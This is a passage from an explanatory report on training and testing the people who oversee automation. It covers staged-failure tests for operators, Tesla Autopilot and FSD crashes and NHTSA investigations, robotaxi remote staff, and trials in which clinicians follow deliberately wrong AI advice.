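| Staged failures | Misses allowed | Catch rate the result supports | Chance that an operator who catches 95% passes | Chance that an operator who catches 99% passes |
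|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 55% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 0 | 74% | 60% | 90% |
| 29 | 0 | 90% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 90% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 90% | 41% | 98% |

The shortest test that supports a 90% catch rate rejects many good operators. Someone who catches 95% of failures would fail it more than three times out of four. A longer test that allows a miss or two sets the same standard and rejects fewer competent people, but it takes more time. Employers may want to allow retakes when they see many good operators fail, but unlimited retakes would let weak operators pass by luck.

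Time is the main obstacle for a short course. If one case in ten is a failure and each case takes a minute, presenting 29 failures takes 290 cases, or nearly five hours. If each case is a five-minute flight, the test takes about 24 hours. Checking for needless interventions is easier because normal cases are plentiful. An operator who makes no needless interventions in 59 normal cases has shown, with the same confidence, that their rate of needless intervention is no more than about 5%.

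The figures also assume that the test failures fairly represent those that occur at work, and that catching one does not make the next easier to catch. If a test spreads 29 failures evenly over five kinds, the operator meets about six of each. Catching all six supports a catch rate of only 61% for that kind. An operator could do well overall but be poor at catching one rare and dangerous failure, so the most serious kind may be worth testing separately.

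A one-day course with five staged failures can therefore identify trainees who are clearly unready, but it can't certify that the rest will catch nine failures in ten. The employer can present the certificate as proof only that someone completed the course and caught five staged failures. It can let new operators work under supervision while they build a longer record over several months. If it needs proof of a 90% catch rate before an operator's first shift, it has to pay for the longer test.

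### How often to requalify

No single practice interval suits every system. Under American rules, pilots who carry no passengers can go almost two years without flying and still fly by visual rules. For instrument flying, which depends more on memory and reasoning, the limit is six months. Casner and colleagues think early research on forgetting influenced this difference. The difference suggests that employers should set different intervals for different duties, and have operators practise diagnosis and rare procedures more often than well-learned physical skills.

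An employer can find out how often its own operators need to practise by retesting randomly chosen groups three, six and 12 months after training. If the groups catch 92% of failures after three months and 86% after six, a steady decline would reach 90% after about four months, so operators should practise again before then. Operators who regularly use a skill at work can wait longer.

Frequent practice doesn't make up for an unsuitable exercise. Both copilots on flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. They would have counted as current under a six-month rule, but they needed an exercise that resembled the failure they met.

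Even in a realistic exercise, people expect something to go wrong, so they watch more closely and recognise it sooner than they would on an ordinary day. More frequent testing will not remove this effect. The pilots in the NASA simulator knew that researchers were observing them, and 15 of 16 still flew until the stall warning sounded. Unprepared crews might do worse. Test scores therefore estimate how well operators perform when they are alert, which is probably better than they will perform after a year without incidents.

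Employers can reduce this bias by planting failures in normal work without notice, as the insurance clerk's supervisor did, wherever a missed one would do no harm. The first planted failure is the most informative, because an operator who has just encountered one will be watching for another. An employer that wants 29 real surprises may therefore need 29 operators, and the result would describe the group's average performance rather than any one person's. Airlines can't plant the worst failures, such as blocked speed probes, on an aircraft full of passengers, so they have to test pilots who know they are in a simulator.

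## Drivers: what to do when users get almost no training

Airlines can ground a pilot who hasn't passed a simulator test, but drivers take no exam before using a system that steers by itself. Kahn and colleagues point out that people often get driver assistance because they bought a newer car, or because a software update arrived with written notes. Most learn what the system does by using it on public roads.

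### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation. The levels describe how a car and its driver divide the work, so a car that can cross a city by itself is still at Level 2 if its driver has to supervise it for the whole trip.

| Level | What the car does | What the driver must still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
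| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road constantly and correct mistakes without being asked |
| 3 | Drives itself in set conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in set conditions, and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nothing |

Levels 2 and 3 fall in what Hawley called the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. A Level 2 driver may have nothing to do for an hour, but must notice any mistake the car makes because the car may not detect it. A Level 3 driver can read email, but may then have to take control at speed without knowing what is around the car. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that such a driver needs at least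 five seconds' warning, and that takeovers go best with 10 to 60 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres in five seconds and 300 metres in ten.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. In 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested it and admitted in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in calls and messages. A few weeks later, on 7 May, a Tesla in Florida drove under a lorry crossing the highway, and the car's driver died. According to Kahn and colleagues, Autopilot had failed to distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel.

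The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated and closed the case without identifying a pattern of defects. It noted that Tesla had by then added a "strike out" rule that turned Autopilot off for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored its alerts.

Holding the wheel proved to be a poor sign of attention. AgriNews (2023) reported that some drivers found the wheel sensor easy to fool and that others held the wheel without watching the road. NHTSA later studied crashes into emergency vehicles that had stopped on the road. According to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*, the emergency crews or their vehicles were visible in the available footage for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes the drivers had their hands on the wheel but did nothing to avoid the collision in the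 last two to five seconds. Nine of those 11 cars gave no alert until the final minute, and four gave none at all.

For its closing report, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because, for example, there was too little data or another vehicle was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes | What the driver needed | What the car could have done |
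|---|---|---|---|
| The car hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 | To be watching the road | Check the driver's attention better |
| The driver turned off the steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 | To know whether the car was steering | Make the change obvious |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 | To know not to use Autopilot there | Refuse to switch on |

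Foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes involving Tesla Autopilot, which killed 14 people. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes the drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard.

These counts can help in deciding what to teach drivers, but they can't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. That would require comparing crash rates on similar roads with and without it. A short course might have prevented some of the crashes on slippery roads, or those in which drivers turned off the steering by accident, because those drivers may have lacked a simple piece of knowledge. It is less likely to have helped the drivers in the largest group, most of whom presumably knew, as McNeill certainly did, that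 they should watch the road.

NHTSA blamed Autopilot's weak checks on drivers' attention, which were a poor match for a system that was easy to switch on and did so much of the driving that it encouraged confidence. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update included no training, only a written summary that owners could skip.

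A software update reaches people who would never attend a course. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars as updated, or 99%. But part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. In April 2024, after identifying 20 crashes that followed the update, the agency opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which appears to be still open. These crashes do not prove that the update failed, because nobody knows how many others it prevented.

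### Full Self-Driving and the courts

Investigators have since turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable Tesla system that also drives on city streets but still requires constant supervision. One investigation concerns reports of cars running red lights, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. Another covers 3.2 million cars and examines whether FSD warns drivers in time when camera visibility is poor.

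FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions impair them. In the crashes described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), one of them fatal, this software either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later version might have made a difference in three of nine incidents. An instructor should teach drivers to treat low sun or dust as the warning, because the car's alert may come too late.

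Crash records could help instructors more than they do. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes an August 2026 crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla crossed a grass median and killed an oncoming driver. Police reported that the Tesla's driver had lost control, but Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged". Tesla's report does not prove that the software was steering when the car left the road, because carmakers must report any fatal crash if such a system was on within 30 seconds of impact. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further cases in the same federal records, parts of which are redacted. Without the redacted details, nobody outside Tesla and the agency can tell which warning signs the drivers missed.

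Courts have begun to divide responsibility between driver and maker. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for a dropped phone while his Tesla was on Autopilot. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killed a 22-year-old woman beside a parked car and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", but a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. In July three state attorneys general asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026). If the verdict stands, carmakers will have a financial reason to design for careless drivers.

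### What names teach drivers

Many owners first learn about a system from its name. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge in the case wrote that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla's marketing had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

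Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of FSD. By February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

The ruling is a legal judgement about what the names suggest, not a measurement of what owners believe. Researchers could measure those beliefs by showing the same system to randomly chosen groups under different names and asking when they would look away from the road. Names are unlikely to be the whole problem. McNeill was Tesla's president, so the name can hardly have misled him, but he became comfortable because the system kept working. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which people who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems. Someone used to FSD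 could therefore expect too much of a rented car with basic lane-keeping, whatever its maker calls it.

### Does training drivers work?

Wang and colleagues tested training with 48 novice drivers, none of whom had used driver assistance, in a simulated Level 3 car. They divided the drivers into three groups of 16:

- One group learned only the basics of using the system.
- Another also discussed real crashes and studied the system's limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibilities.
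- The last group did all of this and also practised taking over.

The drivers then had to take over while busy with other tasks. Those who had taken either of the longer courses looked at the road and reacted sooner. Practice also had other benefits, including smoother steering, lower reported workload and fewer glances of more than two seconds away from the road. The faster reactions are the firmest result (p < 0.0001). Wang and colleagues tested many other measures, and some differences, such as wider visual scanning (p = 0.049), were barely statistically significant, so a few may be due to chance. Trust did not differ between the groups, so the practice probably improved people's skills rather than making them warier.

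At Level 2, teaching drivers what their job is may work better than teaching them what the car can't do. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) compared a course on the system's limitations, a course on the driver's responsibility, and no training. Only the responsibility course helped. One likely reason is that drivers have to be watching the road to catch even a flaw they have memorised, and if they are watching, they can also catch flaws that nobody listed. The drivers did better still in events that the training had covered, much as the students in the life-support experiment became more careful only about the kind of failure they had met.

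Knowing the system's limits matters more when a driver is deciding whether to switch it on. In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) gave some drivers an online course, some the owner's manual and some nothing. All of them then faced simulated road conditions, some safe for activating the automation and some unsafe. The course improved the mental models and behaviour of the drivers who took it.

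Drivers may also benefit from a routine short enough to remember. The RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020) describes a University of Nottingham simulator study of experienced drivers in a Level 3 car. Those who learned a checklist called CHAT, for "check, assess and takeover", behaved in a more measured way than the others and better understood what the car could do.

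The main doubt is whether such benefits survive months of uneventful driving. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people. Those with earlier experience of takeovers and automated cars were less likely to react dangerously late. But research from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that experienced users of driving automation were almost twice as likely to do something distracting with the system on as when driving manually. Less experienced users were less likely to drive distracted with it on, though they tended to be somewhat drowsy. Experience may therefore make drivers better at taking over but less likely to be watching the road when they need to take over. Researchers could test whether the benefits last by training randomly chosen new owners and comparing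 them with untrained owners a year later, using recordings from their cars.

### Cameras and locked roads

Carmakers can monitor a driver's attention continuously, which no course can do. The University of Leeds explains that international rules require steering assistance to prompt drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and to switch off eventually if they don't. In North America, some manufacturers let drivers take their hands off the wheel but monitor them and prompt them to look back at the road when they seem inattentive. Monitoring drivers' eyes makes more sense, given the 11 drivers who crashed into emergency scenes with their hands on the wheel.

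A camera still cannot detect whether drivers understand what they see. Some of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis from a computer aid had opened every reading that contradicted it. Cameras and training may work best together, since the responsibility course helped drivers whose cars already had an attention monitor. Christianson and colleagues similarly want armed forces to consider monitoring operators as well as educating them.

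Carmakers can also lock a feature to approved roads, and some allow hands-off steering only on mapped motorways. The fatal crashes of 2016 and 2019 both happened at intersections, so a lock that excluded roads with crossing traffic would have kept Autopilot off in both places. It probably would not have kept Autopilot off in the New Jersey crash, which happened on a divided highway. A map also can't show whether a road is wet, so the car would have to check road conditions too to prevent crashes like the 145 on slippery roads. Locks based on location or conditions work even on drivers who would ignore a written rule.

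### Robotaxis and their remote staff

A robotaxi removes the driver's duties altogether. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Passengers need no training, but they cannot steer or brake if the car makes a mistake, as the driver of an ordinary Tesla could. On the day the service began, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

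Some of the driver's work moves to remote staff. If a robotaxi meets a blocked street or a police officer directing traffic, it can stop and contact a remote employee, who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a route. Remote staff see less than a driver would, and see it slightly late, so the car has to prevent imminent collisions without relying on them.

These employees are easier to train than millions of car owners because their employer can require courses and tests. They also get far more practice. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis, each car needs help once every five hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. Eight employees on duty would handle 200 requests an hour, or 25 each, and would be busy less than half the time. A problem that each car has once in ten years would occur 100 times a year across the fleet, often enough for instructors to collect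 examples.

The work is hardest when many cars need help at once. If a power cut turned off a city's traffic lights and 300 cars needed help together, the same eight people would take almost 38 minutes to respond to them all. Working faster would shorten the queue only slightly, so the company would also need reserve staff and cars that can stop somewhere safe while they wait.

Companies publish little about how they train remote staff. California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required each company to run a training programme for its remote operators, and to certify that each operator had completed it and held the right licence. Like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the rules let the organisation decide how much training was enough. Regulators could learn more by asking companies for their remote operators' results on staged failures and the longest time a car has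 waited for an operator to respond.

### Should drivers need a special licence?

Wang and colleagues found no widely agreed standard for training people to use driving automation, though some governments have begun to act. After several fatal crashes, China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 that require carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. The association of North American licensing authorities recommends covering these systems in driver education. The UK's Department for Transport has suggested lessons inside the car and demonstrations at the point of sale. Kahn and colleagues call for qualification standards that users would have to meet.

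One way to enforce a standard is to require a licence endorsement, an extra entry showing that the driver has passed a test, as many countries do for motorcycles. This would reach people who skip the written notes and those who rent or borrow a car. But systems differ between manufacturers and change with updates, so a driver might pass in one car and misunderstand the next. A test also may not show whether drivers pay attention when no examiner is beside them, and many of the Autopilot crashes happened because drivers were not paying attention.

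A rough calculation suggests that whether training is worth its cost depends heavily on the length of the course. Suppose one driver for each of the two million recalled Teslas had taken a two-hour course, and their time was worth $20 an hour. The course would have cost about $80 million. If it had prevented half of the 14 deaths that NHTSA linked to misuse, it would have cost about $11 million per life saved, close to the value that US transport officials place on preventing a death. If it had prevented only a tenth of them, the cost would have been nearly $60 million per life. A ten-minute lesson would have cost about $7 million, so preventing a single death would have made it worthwhile. The calculation leaves out injuries and any deaths the agency did not identify, both of which would strengthen the case for training.

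At Level 2, the evidence supports relying mainly on the car's design and adding a short compulsory lesson. The car could give the lesson and keep the feature locked until each driver had watched it fail, answered some questions and practised taking over somewhere safe. It could require a new lesson after an update that changed where the system makes mistakes.

The argument for an endorsement is stronger at Level 3. Drivers of these cars are allowed to look away, so cameras can't be used to make them watch the road, and safety depends more on how well they take over. Practice improved takeovers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but a simulator study of 48 novices is too little evidence to justify a national licensing rule. A government could first require takeover training for a randomly chosen half of new Level 3 owners, then compare how the two halves handle real takeover requests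 over the following year.

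## Clinicians: when trained experts still follow wrong advice

Doctors train for far longer than drivers, and researchers can test them in controlled trials by deliberately giving them wrong AI advice. In these trials, even experienced clinicians often follow it. Medical skill seems to give some protection, but it is much less clear whether a course about AI adds any.

### Advising clinicians and screening cases alone

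Usually the AI advises and the clinician decides. During a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while software draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is one. The US health agency AHRQ warns that this arrangement relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

AI can also determine how much human attention each case gets. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, according to Lund University. In a trial of 105,934 women called MASAI, software scored the mammograms of half the women from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear after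 a clear screening result and before the next round. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the trial is better evidence that the AI did no harm than that it prevented interval cancers.

Every mammogram in MASAI still had a human reader. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) discusses letting software dismiss the lowest-risk images by itself. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so this could save radiologists a lot of time.

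It would also change what people have to do. Suppose 10,000 mammograms include 60 cancers, and the software dismisses half of the images, two of them with cancer. Radiologists then see one cancer per 86 images instead of one per 167, which gives them more practice per image. But however well they read, they can't catch the two cancers they never see. As with a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, the need for competence shifts to the people who set the limits, in this case those who choose the cut-off score and check that it works. If they had a random 500 of the 5,000 dismissed images reread, the sample would have only a 19% chance of including at least one of the two cancers. The hospital would learn more by tracing later cancers back to dismissed images, but this could take years.

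### Planting errors in a chatbot's advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three reviewers who did not know which advice each physician had received then scored the answers.

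| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

About 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores between the two groups was 14 points (95% interval, 8 to 20). The averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points per affected case.

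Some or all of that loss may have come from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled. In an earlier trial with a similar format, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), 58 trained physicians scored 71.4% with a chatbot and 42.6% without one, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. So a physician who recognised the bad advice, ignored it and worked unaided might also have lost about 28 points. Physicians in the two trials scored quite differently, so the match may be a coincidence. But because the 2025 trial with planted errors had no unaided group, it can't show that wrong advice is worse than none.

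Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to see correct, misleading or no AI explanations. Misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it. In an earlier experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy from their baseline to 61.7%. Showing them how the AI had reached its answer raised accuracy to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

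Clinicians also fail to use correct advice. In the earlier chatbot trial, the chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so the physicians must have missed or rejected some good advice. A course that only made clinicians more suspicious could lead them to reject more of it.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help before the consultation with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that doctors were not just copying the chatbot. The comparison does not show whether they would have caught a serious error.

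### Medical skill helps, but not enough

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

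Later studies found a similar pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), wrong AI feedback cut accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports that among 20 residents judging written breast imaging cases, those with more radiological training had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias. Researchers cannot randomly assign expertise, so experienced clinicians may differ in other ways, such as being warier of new technology. Still, it makes sense that people who can judge a mammogram themselves are harder to mislead.

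Clinicians' stated trust in AI is a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. The pilot contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied on AI much less. The dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, so greater skill may again explain the difference. Hospitals should therefore test their staff with wrong advice even if the staff report healthy scepticism in surveys.

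### Did AI make Polish doctors worse at colonoscopy?

If medical skill is the main protection, a tool that weakened it would be dangerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, over about three months before the software arrived and three months after.

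| Colonoscopies | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall in unaided colonoscopies was statistically significant (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But the study cannot establish that the doctors lost skill, because other things changed during the same months and there were no comparison centres where doctors worked without AI.

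Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could not fully adjust for this, partly because 37% of the records for unaided colonoscopies gave no reason for the examination. Detection was also lower with the AI on than before the AI arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. Either a change in patients or doctors searching less carefully, whether the AI was on or off, would explain this.

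Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women so much more, and a group of five could easily have had three unusually good months. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

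Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been less attentive rather than less able. They were still using the AI on other days and may have got used to waiting for its boxes. That habit might disappear soon after the AI is removed, whereas a lost skill would take practice to recover. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, but these were too rare for the study to rule that out.

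In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation" as another explanation. Doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or to deciding what to do about each polyp. They argue that this shift is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether the doctors improved at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

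#### A Norwegian follow-up

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
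|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped less experienced doctors while it was on, but neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. The less experienced doctors seemed to keep a four-point gain, but it almost vanished once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did 44% of the group's colonoscopies in the first period and 12% in the last. That shift raised the group's average, and would have done so even if no doctor had improved.

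The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian study also does not rule out a real loss, since its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points and it had no group that never used AI. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, but the doctors may have been improving for other reasons.

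For trainees, the concern is whether they learn the skill at all. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who first trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so personal differences could explain the result.

A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not for six months, then have all of them search the same recorded colonoscopies unaided. Using the same recordings would remove differences between patients, though it would not test how well doctors handle the camera.

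### What professional bodies teach

In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. It recommends that doctors be competent without AI before they use it. They should then learn basic AI concepts, practise with approved systems, and study both automation bias and the opposite tendency to dismiss a tool after seeing it fail. The curriculum also recommends that hospitals monitor detection rates before, during and after a tool's introduction.

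A useful course also has to cover the particular tool. The table lists several examples from the colonoscopy literature, with a practical response to each in the last column.

| What to teach | Example | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient population | A tool may miss abnormal tissue in people with inflammatory bowel disease if its training data did not cover it | Search as if the tool were off |
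| False alarms | Light reflecting off normal tissue can look like a polyp | Move the camera and look again |
| Harder targets | Serrated polyps look different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to find | Practise on recorded examples |
| Limits of the tool | It gives no warning if part of the bowel never came into view | Check coverage and take enough time |

Instructors can teach the first row only if suppliers disclose the facts it covers. The World Endoscopy Organization's *The legal and ethical framework for AI in gastrointestinal endoscopy* (2025) asks for open reporting of the demographics of the patients whose data were used to train and test each tool.

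The European curriculum rests on expert opinion because its writers found no suitable prospective studies. At least 90% of voters agreed with the statements on AI concepts, practical training and bias, but a vote can't show that a course changes decisions. The chatbot trials in Pakistan can't show it either, because every participant had taken a course. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit from chatbot access among American physicians who had not taken the 20-hour course. Comparing that result with the Pakistani trials doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the physicians and cases also differed.

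Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends more active teaching, in which clinicians assess the patient before seeing the AI's advice and practise on simulated cases where that advice is deliberately wrong. These cases resemble the staged failures that helped students in the life-support experiments, but the approach still needs a trial with clinicians.

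Medical schools could run such a trial cheaply. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then did an exercise with a chatbot. If a school randomly chose half of its students to do the exercise before the lecture, it could test whether the lecture helps students reject wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

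### Changing what clinicians see

The evidence is better for changing how the advice appears. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases, again with errors in three of the chatbot's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

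The traffic light may work less well in practice. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may recognise a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all the models share a misconception, the light will be green and physicians may feel safer than they would without it. They would then need to learn when the traffic light fails, as well as when the chatbot does.

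Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. A hospital could have its software hide the advice until the clinician has entered a provisional diagnosis. This would take longer, and clinicians in a hurry might type anything to reveal the answer, so the hospital should check whether the provisional diagnoses are serious attempts.

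### How medicine differs from air defence

A clinician can often form an independent opinion by examining the patient, or at least the original image. The Patriot crews of 2003 could check the computer's classification against little except other readings on the same displays. A radiologist can therefore learn to disagree with an AI by getting better at reading images, while a missile operator depends much more on knowing how the system fails. Radiologists lose this advantage when an AI dismisses images that none of them see.

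Clinicians also usually have more time, although in colonoscopy the doctor has to notice polyps as they pass the camera. The physicians in the chatbot trials had more than 12 minutes per case, compared with a minute or less for the crew that shot down the Tornado. The physicians still failed to make up for many of the errors, so time to check is not enough by itself.

Hospitals see enough cases to measure performance. American Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements in 2003, while the four Polish centres carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies in six months. Judging one doctor is much harder, because a hospital would need about 800 of that doctor's colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%. That could take years. Doctors can't easily judge themselves either, because lab results show when they have removed something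 harmless, but nobody tells them when they have missed an adenoma.

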